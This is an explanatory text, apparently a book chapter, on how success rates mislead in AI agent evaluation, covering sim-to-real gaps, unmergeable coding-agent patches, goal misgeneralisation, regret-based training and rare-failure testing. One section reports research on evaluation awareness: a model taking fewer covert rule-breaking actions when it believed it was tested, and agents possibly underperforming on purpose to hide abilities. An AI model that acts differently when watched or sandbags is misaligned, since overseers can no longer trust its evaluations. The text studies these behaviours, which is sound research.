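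| Model | Pickup, simulated | Pickup, real | Blocks, simulated | Blocks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 0 of 20 | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| After LIBERO | 39.9% | 6 of 20 | 17.0% | 1 of 10 |
| Final | 71.2% | 12 of 20 | 78.8% | 6 of 10 |

The order is the same in all four columns, and every real rate is lower than the simulated one. The size of the gap is uncertain, because 12 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, which includes the simulated 71.2. The original model's result is less likely to be due to chance, since at its simulated rates it would fail all 30 real trials only about 3 percent of the time. However, in 25 of its 30 failures the model used up its limit of 25 moves, so the rules of the real test may be partly responsible. The real robot was also a different type from the simulated one.

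The final model succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, or 60 percent, on two tasks that it had practised in simulation. On RoboDojo's full set of 42 tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 540 simulated episodes, and 15 of those successes came from the same two tasks. The real trials are good evidence that the trained skills carry over to a physical robot, but they give little information about how the model would do on other tasks.

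### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Unlike an agent trained under simulated lighting, a coding agent works on the same kind of files in a test as in real use, but its success is judged differently. Automatic tests check what a program does, while the people who maintain it also have to read, extend and repair the code. A change that fixes the bug, rather than just passing a weak test, may still be unusable to them.

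In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing changes was ready to merge into the projects. The changes typically lacked adequate documentation or tests of their own, or they broke the project's rules on formatting and code quality. The reviewers estimated that a passing change needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average. The agent saved some labour, but its 38 percent success rate overstated how much finished work it produced.

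In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) written by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was badly written, broke other parts of the program, or did not properly solve the problem.

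Reviewers are fallible too. The maintainers also judged human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR adjusted its estimate of one half for this strictness. The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally receive comments and revise the work, so the result measures how often the first version is good enough. An agent that can respond to a review might do better.

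If half of every agent's passing changes were usable, test scores would be double the rate of usable changes but would still rank the agents correctly. If the usable share differs between agents, the ranking can be wrong. An agent that passes 60 percent of tasks, with half of its passing changes usable, delivers 30 usable changes per 100 tasks, fewer than the 35 from an agent that passes 50 percent with 70 percent usable.

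### When an agent recognises a test

Unlike a maze agent, a language-model agent has learned from texts that describe AI tests, and it can sometimes tell from an artificial file name or an unlikely story that it is in one. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently there than it would in real use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During an experimental training run, the share of test episodes in which the model stated in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. This measure of evaluation awareness can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and it can rise if a model merely becomes more inclined to mention a suspicion it already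 had.

The effect on a success rate depends on what the agent does with its suspicion. Suppose awareness occurs in a share a of test episodes and never in real use, and that the agent would succeed at the same tasks with probability s₁ when aware and s₀ when unaware. Then

test rate − real rate = a(s₁ − s₀)

If an agent suspects a test in 20.6 percent of its test runs, and the extra care it then takes raises its success rate in those runs by ten points, its overall test rate will be about two points too high. If it deliberately does worse when it suspects a test, perhaps to hide an ability, the rate will be too low. If the suspicion doesn't change how it acts, the rate is unbiased, however often the agent mentions being tested.

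To find s₁ − s₀, researchers have to change the agent's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Comparing aware and unaware episodes in the ordinary results isn't enough, because an agent may recognise a test more often when the task is badly made, and badly made tasks can be unusually easy or hard. Apollo Research and OpenAI changed awareness by altering the model's reasoning, and the model took fewer *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule, when it believed it was being tested. The model can therefore look more honest in tests than it would in real use. This doesn't show that its success rate on coding or office tasks is too high, because hiding a broken rule is different from completing a task.

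## What if the agent is skilled in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal?

The robot arm that fetched the alphabet soup when asked for the tomato sauce could still grasp well. Its failure is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Here, as in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent has a goal if an observer can view its behaviour as achieving that goal, whether or not anything in its network represents it.

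### CoinRun's moved coin

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI's generalisation experiments. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

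No success rate measured in training could have warned the researchers. Let S_coin equal 1 if the agent takes the coin, and let S_end equal 1 if it reaches the end of the level. In every training level the coin is at the end, so the two always have the same value, and

E[S_coin] = E[S_end]

An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just runs right can therefore have the same success rate. Testing on more levels from the same generator doesn't distinguish them, because the coin is at the end in those too. The levels varied in layout and difficulty, which is why the agents' skill carried over, but not in the coin's position, the one feature that separated the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

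Researchers can sometimes find the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy was a decision tree, a readable list of if-then choices, and reading it showed that the agent had learned to solve that layout but not the general task. A neural network has too many parameters to read this way.

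### Skill and preference

After the coin has moved, the result depends on what the testers count. Suppose a laboratory tests three agents on 100 such levels and lets each episode continue after the agent takes the coin:

| Agent | Took the coin | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| A: runs to the end | 30 | 90 |
| B: heads for the coin but usually hits an obstacle | 30 | 10 |
| C: heads for the coin and stays there | 90 | 5 |

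A and B do equally badly when measured by coins collected, although A has kept its skill and B has lost it. If we instead measure how often the agents reach the end, A does very well and C very badly, even though only C does the task.

The remedy is to measure skill and preference separately. Skill is how often or how quickly the agent reaches any of the possible goals. Preference is which goal it reaches first when it could reach either. A and B differ in skill, and A and C differ in preference.

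A preference measure also needs a baseline, because an agent can run into the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. If that happened in 30 of the 100 levels above, agent A's 30 coins would be no evidence that the coin attracted it. In the experiments, even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so they probably didn't ignore it completely.

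The researchers counted an agent that died or got stuck as failing for lack of skill, and one that reached the end without the coin as pursuing the wrong goal. They counted the first kind of failure on training levels and the second on altered levels, so the two rates come from different tests. But an agent that reaches the end of an altered level has kept much of its skill.

The same success rates can fit more than two goals. The agents might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to stand. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right". But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that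 estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

### How low is low?

Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralisation formally. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and its path is more likely to have come from an agent pursuing some goal than from a "device", a policy without one. They calculated both probabilities in a small grid where the goal or the starting point had moved. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 percent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck elsewhere.

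*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward. This matters in practice because whether 30 coins in 100 levels is low depends on how many an agent would hit by accident and how many a good agent could reach. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they would call the failure a loss of skill. The formal calculation is impractical in large environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, so most studies use simpler measures.

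### A yellow gem or a red line

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 episodes, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to go to yellow things.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the software in this comparison shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agent's preference for the gem could therefore have come from not seeing the line.

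They redrew both objects to keep them visible, and used mazes of 5 by 5 tiles with no dead ends so that the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

A test episode ended when the agent reached either object, so the researchers measured skill by the average number of steps per episode. A trained agent needed about four steps and a random one about 96. They measured preference by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they treated 80 percent as a full preference.

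The first agent reached the yellow gem before the red line 81 percent of the time, in four steps on average. It was fully skilled, and its preference for the gem was as strong as the test could show. Without the baseline, the 81 percent figure might make that preference look weaker than it was.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents with different seeds and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. Most preferred the gem to the red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. Some agents lost skill when the line was blue. The original test with a red line suggested that the agents generalise by colour, but a laboratory that used a green line could have concluded that many of them generalise by shape.

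The likely explanation is how the agents receive colours. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue *channels*. Pure yellow consists of red and green, so on a black background a yellow object appears in both channels. A red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green one. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the red channel can therefore see the gem but not a green line. An agent that uses the green channel can see the green line but not a red one. Either channel is enough to solve every training maze, so nothing in training favours one over the other.

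To test this, the researchers removed the background textures and trained another 100 agents. If an agent prefers a green line to a red one, it probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The agents clearly tended to follow this pattern, which accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents in their preference for the gem. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

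The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. The training runs differed only in their seed, but the seed set both the network's starting weights and the training levels, so it's unclear which was responsible.

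If one agent in 512 is an exception, a laboratory that trained ten agents would have only about a 2 percent chance of including one. The true frequency is very uncertain, since a single case in 512 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also looked for outliers in many comparisons, which made finding some more likely. But each comparison used 1,000 test levels, so chance in the test episodes can't explain a strong preference.

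### Shape over colour in 2026

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a related experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then placed two objects in new mazes. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded whether the agent reached the first object, the second or neither within 200 steps. Recording "neither" separately helps distinguish a loss of skill from a preference for one object.

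In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but the preference depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The experiment shows that agents don't always generalise by colour, but it doesn't refute the 2022 study's result, because that study used different images and a different network.

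The agents' preferences were fairly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Behaviour outside training can thus be consistent enough to measure, even when nobody intended that behaviour.

Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals in succession. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. One could not detect this preference from a high success rate in the second stage, because the mazes in that stage contained no diamond. They used only one seed for each training sequence, so the general patterns averaged over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's results.

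### Following a misleading partner

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward was right throughout training. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated 3D world. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

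In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so in principle it had the information it needed to stop and look for the correct order. Training had rewarded it only for visiting the right spheres, never for following the partner. However, training also included a separate exercise in predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

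When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down for comparison, the agent lost skill and got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1 in this world, but the agent with the misleading partner scored far below that. An agent must still be able to find its way around to do so much worse than chance. A success rate can't fall below zero, so if success meant completing the correct order, both failures could show up as 0 percent.

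The change in setting can be as small as a longer time limit. In another of their examples, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem because they had experienced the monster-free stage during training.

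Most of these cases don't show how common goal misgeneralisation is, because researchers designed them to produce it. The agent with the misleading partner is an exception, since its developers built it for other research.

### Regret and the rare levels that matter

More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. But in a maze where the cheese always lay somewhere in the upper right region during training, agents relied on its location until the researchers made that region quite large. In both cases the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

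Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training methods that search for the important levels automatically. These methods use *regret*, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's result:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The maximum is over all possible policies π′. If the best policy would earn 0.9 in a maze and the agent earns 0.2, the agent's regret is 0.7. In a maze with no route to the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the regret is also 0. Searching for high regret therefore skips impossible mazes, while searching for low scores would select them.

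Standard training aims for the highest average reward, which rare levels hardly affect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese lies in the corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than training's margin of error. Their theorem doesn't predict how often training will produce such a policy.

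The alternative is to minimise the highest regret on any level. A program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner.

In theory, this prevents the agent from keeping the wrong goal. If a policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy could be optimal on every level, with zero regret everywhere. If training comes within a small margin ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on each level, and so is its average regret over any collection of levels, including those it meets after training. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of a level. It also requires that the adversary can produce levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

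### Where the practical methods fell short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-worlds, where a mouse moved through generated mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that collected every key wasted time.

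The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one, then tested the agents only on such levels. Standard training produced the wrong goal unless that share reached about 10 percent in the corner and key worlds, or about 1 percent in the dish world. The agents were still skilled, since they did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in the test levels. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough, so the threshold varies by environment.

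They compared this with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ saves the randomly drawn levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same and also makes small edits to the saved levels. When 1 percent of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner, all versions of both methods taught the agent to go for the cheese, while standard training did not.

When levels that separated the goals were even rarer, some of the regret-based versions failed too. PLR⊥ can't replay a level it has never drawn. ACCEL could create the missing levels by editing others, but in the main experiments its edits never turned an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. In additional tests where its edits could do this, ACCEL kept the agent from pursuing the wrong goal even when none of the original training levels separated the goals.

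Regret was also hard to estimate, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible result on a level. The practical versions instead used the best result the agent had ever achieved there. Suppose a level has three chests that the mouse could open, but it has never opened more than one. If it usually opens one, its estimated regret is about zero even though it misses two chests each time, so the adversary has no reason to choose that level. In the key world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

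When the researchers instead used a solver that calculated the best possible result exactly, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Such a solver is feasible for small mazes, but nobody can calculate the best possible result for most other tasks.

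## How can average success hide the levels where an agent fails?

Two maze agents with the same 90 percent success rate can fail in different ways. Agent A fails one episode in ten, on average, on every level. Agent B always solves 90 of its 100 levels and never solves the other ten. With one episode per level, both succeed about 90 times, and the laboratory can't tell them apart. With ten episodes per level, it can, because A solves most levels eight, nine or ten times, while B solves each level either ten times or never.

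A user who can retry a failed maze will do well with agent A, but agent B will fail the same maze again. If the user's mazes all resemble the ten levels where B fails, B is useless to that user.

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of success separates the two agents. It is the mean success rate on the worst given percentage of levels:

CVaR at α percent = average of p(θ) over the α percent of levels where p(θ) is lowest

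Here p(θ) is the agent's true success rate on level θ.

| Levels included | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Worst 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Worst 50% | 90% | 80% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures like these for safety-critical tasks. Its formula averages the largest losses, such as the longest delays, instead of the lowest success rates.

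### Mazes designed by hand

Researchers in *unsupervised environment design*, the study of how to choose training levels, usually test their agents on a small set of hand-designed mazes. The regret-based methods PLR⊥ and ACCEL come from this field. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, so success on them is weak evidence of success in general. They also point out that researchers in the field claim to produce agents that cope with the worst solvable levels, and that a few fixed mazes don't test this claim.

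*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reports results on hand-designed problems, two of which, judging by their names, differ only in whether the object is a red key or a red ball. Agents trained with one version of PLR⊥ solved the key problem 62 percent of the time and the ball problem 2 percent of the time. A designer who chose key problems over ball problems would therefore have reported a much higher average.

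Hand-designed levels are still useful because they can show how an agent performs on tasks people care about, as Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge. They can also include features that a random generator almost never produces, such as the locked doors in Mead and colleagues' test mazes.

### Testing an agent on its own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
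2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Find the α percent of levels on which it succeeded least often.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its mean success rate in the new episodes.

They repeat this for every training seed and for several values of α. At 1 percent, the result covers an agent's 100 worst levels. Each agent has its own worst levels, so the agents being compared usually face different mazes in the last step. The levels must be solvable because otherwise the worst ones would include mazes with no route to the goal, where every agent scores zero.

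They used the test to compare existing training methods with their own, *Sampling For Learnability* (SFL). SFL estimates the agent's success rate p on many random levels and trains it on those with the highest p(1 − p). This product is largest at p = 0.5, so the agent practises on levels it solves sometimes but not always.

In JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses a laser scanner to steer around obstacles, the training methods had similar average success rates over all levels. But SFL did better than the existing methods on the worst α% of levels, for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed test, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random mazes. Someone who tested only on the hand-designed mazes could have concluded that the training method hardly mattered.

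This is probably because the older methods spent much of the training on levels the agent had already mastered. The agent's average success rate was 84 to 85 percent on the levels PLR saved for further practice and 94 to 97 percent on those ACCEL saved, compared with 59 percent on the levels SFL selected.

Rutherford and colleagues also compared the methods level by level. For each level, they calculated two methods' success rates, averaged over training seeds, and placed the level on a grid with one method on each axis. Levels that both methods always solve fall in the top right corner, and levels far from the diagonal are those where one method did clearly better. Two methods with equal averages can produce very different grids, because they may tie on every level or each do better on half of them. In JaxNav, most levels were in the top right corner, and SFL did better on more of the rest.

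In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on the worst levels in Minigrid, and SFL did not keep its lead. Their own method, NCC, strongly outperformed all others when it chose training levels by regret, which can be calculated exactly in Minigrid. They left out single-robot JaxNav because its results were "highly saturated", which left little room for a better method to stand out.

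### Why the worst levels need a second test

The last step of the test is needed even though the laboratory already has ten episodes for every level. An agent does badly on some levels only through bad luck, and ranking the levels by their results puts those levels near the bottom. This selection bias makes the agent look worse on the lowest-ranked levels than it is, just as it makes the best of ten checkpoints look too good.

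Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50 percent on every level, and the laboratory runs four episodes on each. Chance alone produces these results:

| Successes in four episodes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of levels | 6.25% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% | 6.25% |

The worst quarter consists of the 6.25 percent of levels with no successes and another 18.75 percent with one success in four. Its average is

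(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 = 0.1875

so the agent appears to succeed only 19 percent of the time on its worst quarter, although no level is harder for it than any other. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated 2,000 such levels and also got 0.19. When they ranked the levels by one set of episodes and scored them on another, they got 0.49, close to the true 0.50.

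Running ten episodes per level reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Agent A succeeds 90 percent of the time on every level, but it would appear to succeed only about 72 percent of the time on its worst tenth of levels if the laboratory used the same episodes to select those levels and to score them. Agent B would score zero on its worst tenth with or without a second test.

The second test is also biased, but less so. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40 percent on a quarter of the levels and 60 percent on the rest. If the levels are ranked after four episodes each, fewer than half of those in the worst quarter belong there. The second test would then average about 51 percent on that quarter instead of the correct 40, while reusing the first episodes would give about 20. On average, the true figure lies between the two results, and they move closer together as the number of episodes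 per level grows.

### Fourteen ways to train a walking robot

Gilewicz and colleagues used separate episodes to compare 14 training curricula, which are rules for choosing what an agent practises on. They trained simulated versions of five four-legged robots to walk over uneven ground, with five seeds for each robot and curriculum, for a total of 350 runs. Eight numbers define each level, including the slope, stair height and gap width. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point.

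No curriculum was best everywhere. The researchers compared the methods on four sets of levels for each of the five robots. In each comparison, the top group included the method with the best average and any that were not significantly below it. A standard curriculum for legged robots, which moves to harder terrain after successes and to easier terrain when the robot covers too little ground, was in the top group in 13 of the 20 comparisons. ACCEL was in it 11 times. Training only on random terrain at full difficulty was never in it, even when the test used exactly that kind of terrain.

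Easy practice accounts for much of the difference. On moderately difficult terrain, the Barkour robot succeeded 20.9 percent of the time after training at full difficulty and 59.5 percent after training on random terrain at a tenth of that difficulty. On the Go1 robot, however, easy practice matched the standard curriculum on random terrain (61.6 and 62.3 percent) but did worse on structured terrain, a kind neither method had trained on (38.6 and 45.8 percent). For three of the five robots, the method that did best on random terrain did not do best on structured terrain.

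The top groups need some caution, because a method can be in one due to inconsistent results. On one robot, a method that averaged 70.3 percent was in the top group, while one that averaged 90.2 percent was not. The first method's results varied so much between seeds that, with five runs, its average was not significantly below the best.

The table compares success on all moderately difficult levels with success on the worst quarter, for agents trained at full difficulty and agents trained with the standard curriculum.

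| Robot | Full-difficulty training, all levels | Full-difficulty training, worst quarter | Standard curriculum, all levels | Standard curriculum, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 84.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 27.4% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 13.4% | 60.1% | 51.9% |

The W01-TEK robot resembles agent A. If it had always failed on a tenth of the levels, those levels would have made up 40 percent of its worst quarter, and it could have scored at most 60 percent there. Many of its failures may have little to do with terrain, since it also failed 12.7 percent of the time on flat ground after full-difficulty training. Barkour's failures depend more on the level. Because each level was ranked using only four episodes, the real gap between Barkour's average and its worst quarter may be larger than the table shows.

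On four of the five robots, every method in the top group on the worst quarter of levels was also in the top group across all levels. The highest averages therefore did not come from sacrificing performance on the hardest terrain. Here the worst-level results mostly agreed with the average, whereas in JaxNav they showed a difference that the average had hidden.

Gilewicz and colleagues also accounted for chance in the level-by-level comparison. They pooled 40 episodes per level for each method, so even two identical agents with a true success rate of 50 percent would differ by about nine points on a typical level. They therefore calculated the average difference that chance in the episodes alone would produce, and compared the measured difference with it. This calculation doesn't include luck in training, so two groups of five agents trained by the same method could still differ by more.

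### Which levels count as solvable?

A search program can determine whether a maze has a route to the goal, but no comparable program can determine whether a given robot could cross a given stretch of stairs and gaps. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore call a level solvable if any trained agent from any of the 14 methods succeeded on it at least once. They use one set of episodes to decide which levels are solvable and another to score the agents, then swap the sets and average the results.

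With this definition, the denominator depends on which other agents took part. Suppose an agent always solves 190 of 1,000 levels and the tested agents together solve 400. Its success rate on the solvable levels is 190/400, or 47.5 percent. If the laboratory adds a method that solves 100 further levels, the rate falls to 190/500, or 38 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore limit comparisons on this measure to a single robot.

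More attempts also make more levels count as solvable. With 14 methods, five seeds and four episodes, each level gets 280 attempts. Even if each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, a level would have a 94 percent chance of counting as solvable. A level that no method solves may be impossible or just too hard for current agents, so leaving it out can hide the failures that a worst-level test is meant to expose. This matters most on the hardest terrain, where the best method succeeded on at most 5 percent of levels for three of the five robots.

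### Searching for rare failures

Even 10,000 levels are too few if an agent fails extremely rarely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The typical agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A test with 10,000 starting poses and ten episodes on each would have a 40 percent chance of producing no falls. By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of observing at least one fall requires about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on.

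The other task was driving a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, where any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The typical agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

To find such failures faster, Uesato and colleagues used records of the agent's training. Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the finished one, and many of their failures happen in the same kinds of situation as its failures. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, selected the one with the highest predicted risk and ran an episode there. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

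The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents per task.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times fewer |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times fewer |

The time saving was smaller because the network had to be trained first. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the guided search took six minutes after 70 minutes of training the network.

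The search draws its starting conditions from the ordinary range, so it doesn't create artificially hard situations. But it selects the most dangerous of those conditions, so one fall per 33 episodes is not the agent's ordinary failure rate.

### From finding failures to counting them

*Importance sampling* estimates the ordinary failure rate from a test that deliberately favours dangerous situations. It gives each failure a weight that corrects for how often the test selected its situation:

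estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ W · F

F is 1 if the episode failed and 0 otherwise. W is the probability of the situation under ordinary conditions divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose one maze in 1,000 contains a long corridor, and an agent fails in half of those mazes but never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.05 percent, so 1,000 random episodes would probably contain no failures. If the laboratory uses corridor mazes for half of its 1,000 episodes, it will see about 250 failures. It can correct for the extra corridor mazes by weighting each failure by their normal frequency divided by their test frequency, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 250 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.05 percent, which matches the true rate.

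Uesato and colleagues used their risk predictions to decide how often to test each starting condition. They wanted an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate, with 95 percent reliability. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

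The estimates also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. By the end, random testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The guided test selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. Choosing the last version would have been a poor rule, because later versions weren't always safer.

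Recent studies apply the same idea to robots and language models. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to collect 100 failures, so the researchers tested risky situations more often. They still gave every situation some chance of being selected, in case they had misjudged which situations were risky.

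*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies language models on benchmarks where they almost never fail. The title refers to a success rate of 99.999 percent, and establishing that rate would take about 300,000 random episodes without a failure. The researchers found that failures cluster among certain kinds of questions. Their method samples questions over several rounds, shifting each time towards the kinds that produced failures. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this technique for their humanoid because collecting enough failures from the finished agent would have taken more episodes than training it.

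### What a search can miss

Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier agents fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. If training removes all the early failures but leaves or creates a different one, the network that guides the search has no examples of it and may miss it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common methods of searching for failures usually cover only a limited part of the situations in which a system fails.

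An estimate that looks precise can also be badly wrong if the test rarely includes one kind of failure. Suppose the maze agent also fails half the time in spiral mazes, which are as common as corridors, but the laboratory's test selects a spiral only once in 100,000 episodes. The true failure rate is now 0.1 percent. A test of 1,000 episodes will almost always contain no spiral, and the estimate will be about 0.05 percent, half the true value. If the agent does fail in a spiral during the test, that one failure has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test produces many failures.

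Neither a worst-level figure nor a search can reveal failures on levels that the generator doesn't produce. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated their Minigrid test with at most 30 walls per maze instead of 60, the training methods performed very similarly even on their worst levels. The humanoid's starting poses came from recordings of another agent that was standing successfully, so a search among them can't find failures from poses that the other agent never adopted, such as those after a hard push.

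Finding no failures in a search is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in random testing. The rule of three doesn't apply to episodes that a search selected. A search in the wrong places will find nothing, however often the agent fails elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues saw this with a simpler method, which retried the starts that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid agents didn't fall from any of these starts, although it still fell in random testing.

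They suggest running random testing and the guided test side by side. If random testing finds several failures, the laboratory uses the random estimate. Otherwise, it uses the guided estimate. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, and it protects against a bad guide when failures are common enough for random testing to find them. For rarer failures, the result still depends on the guide.
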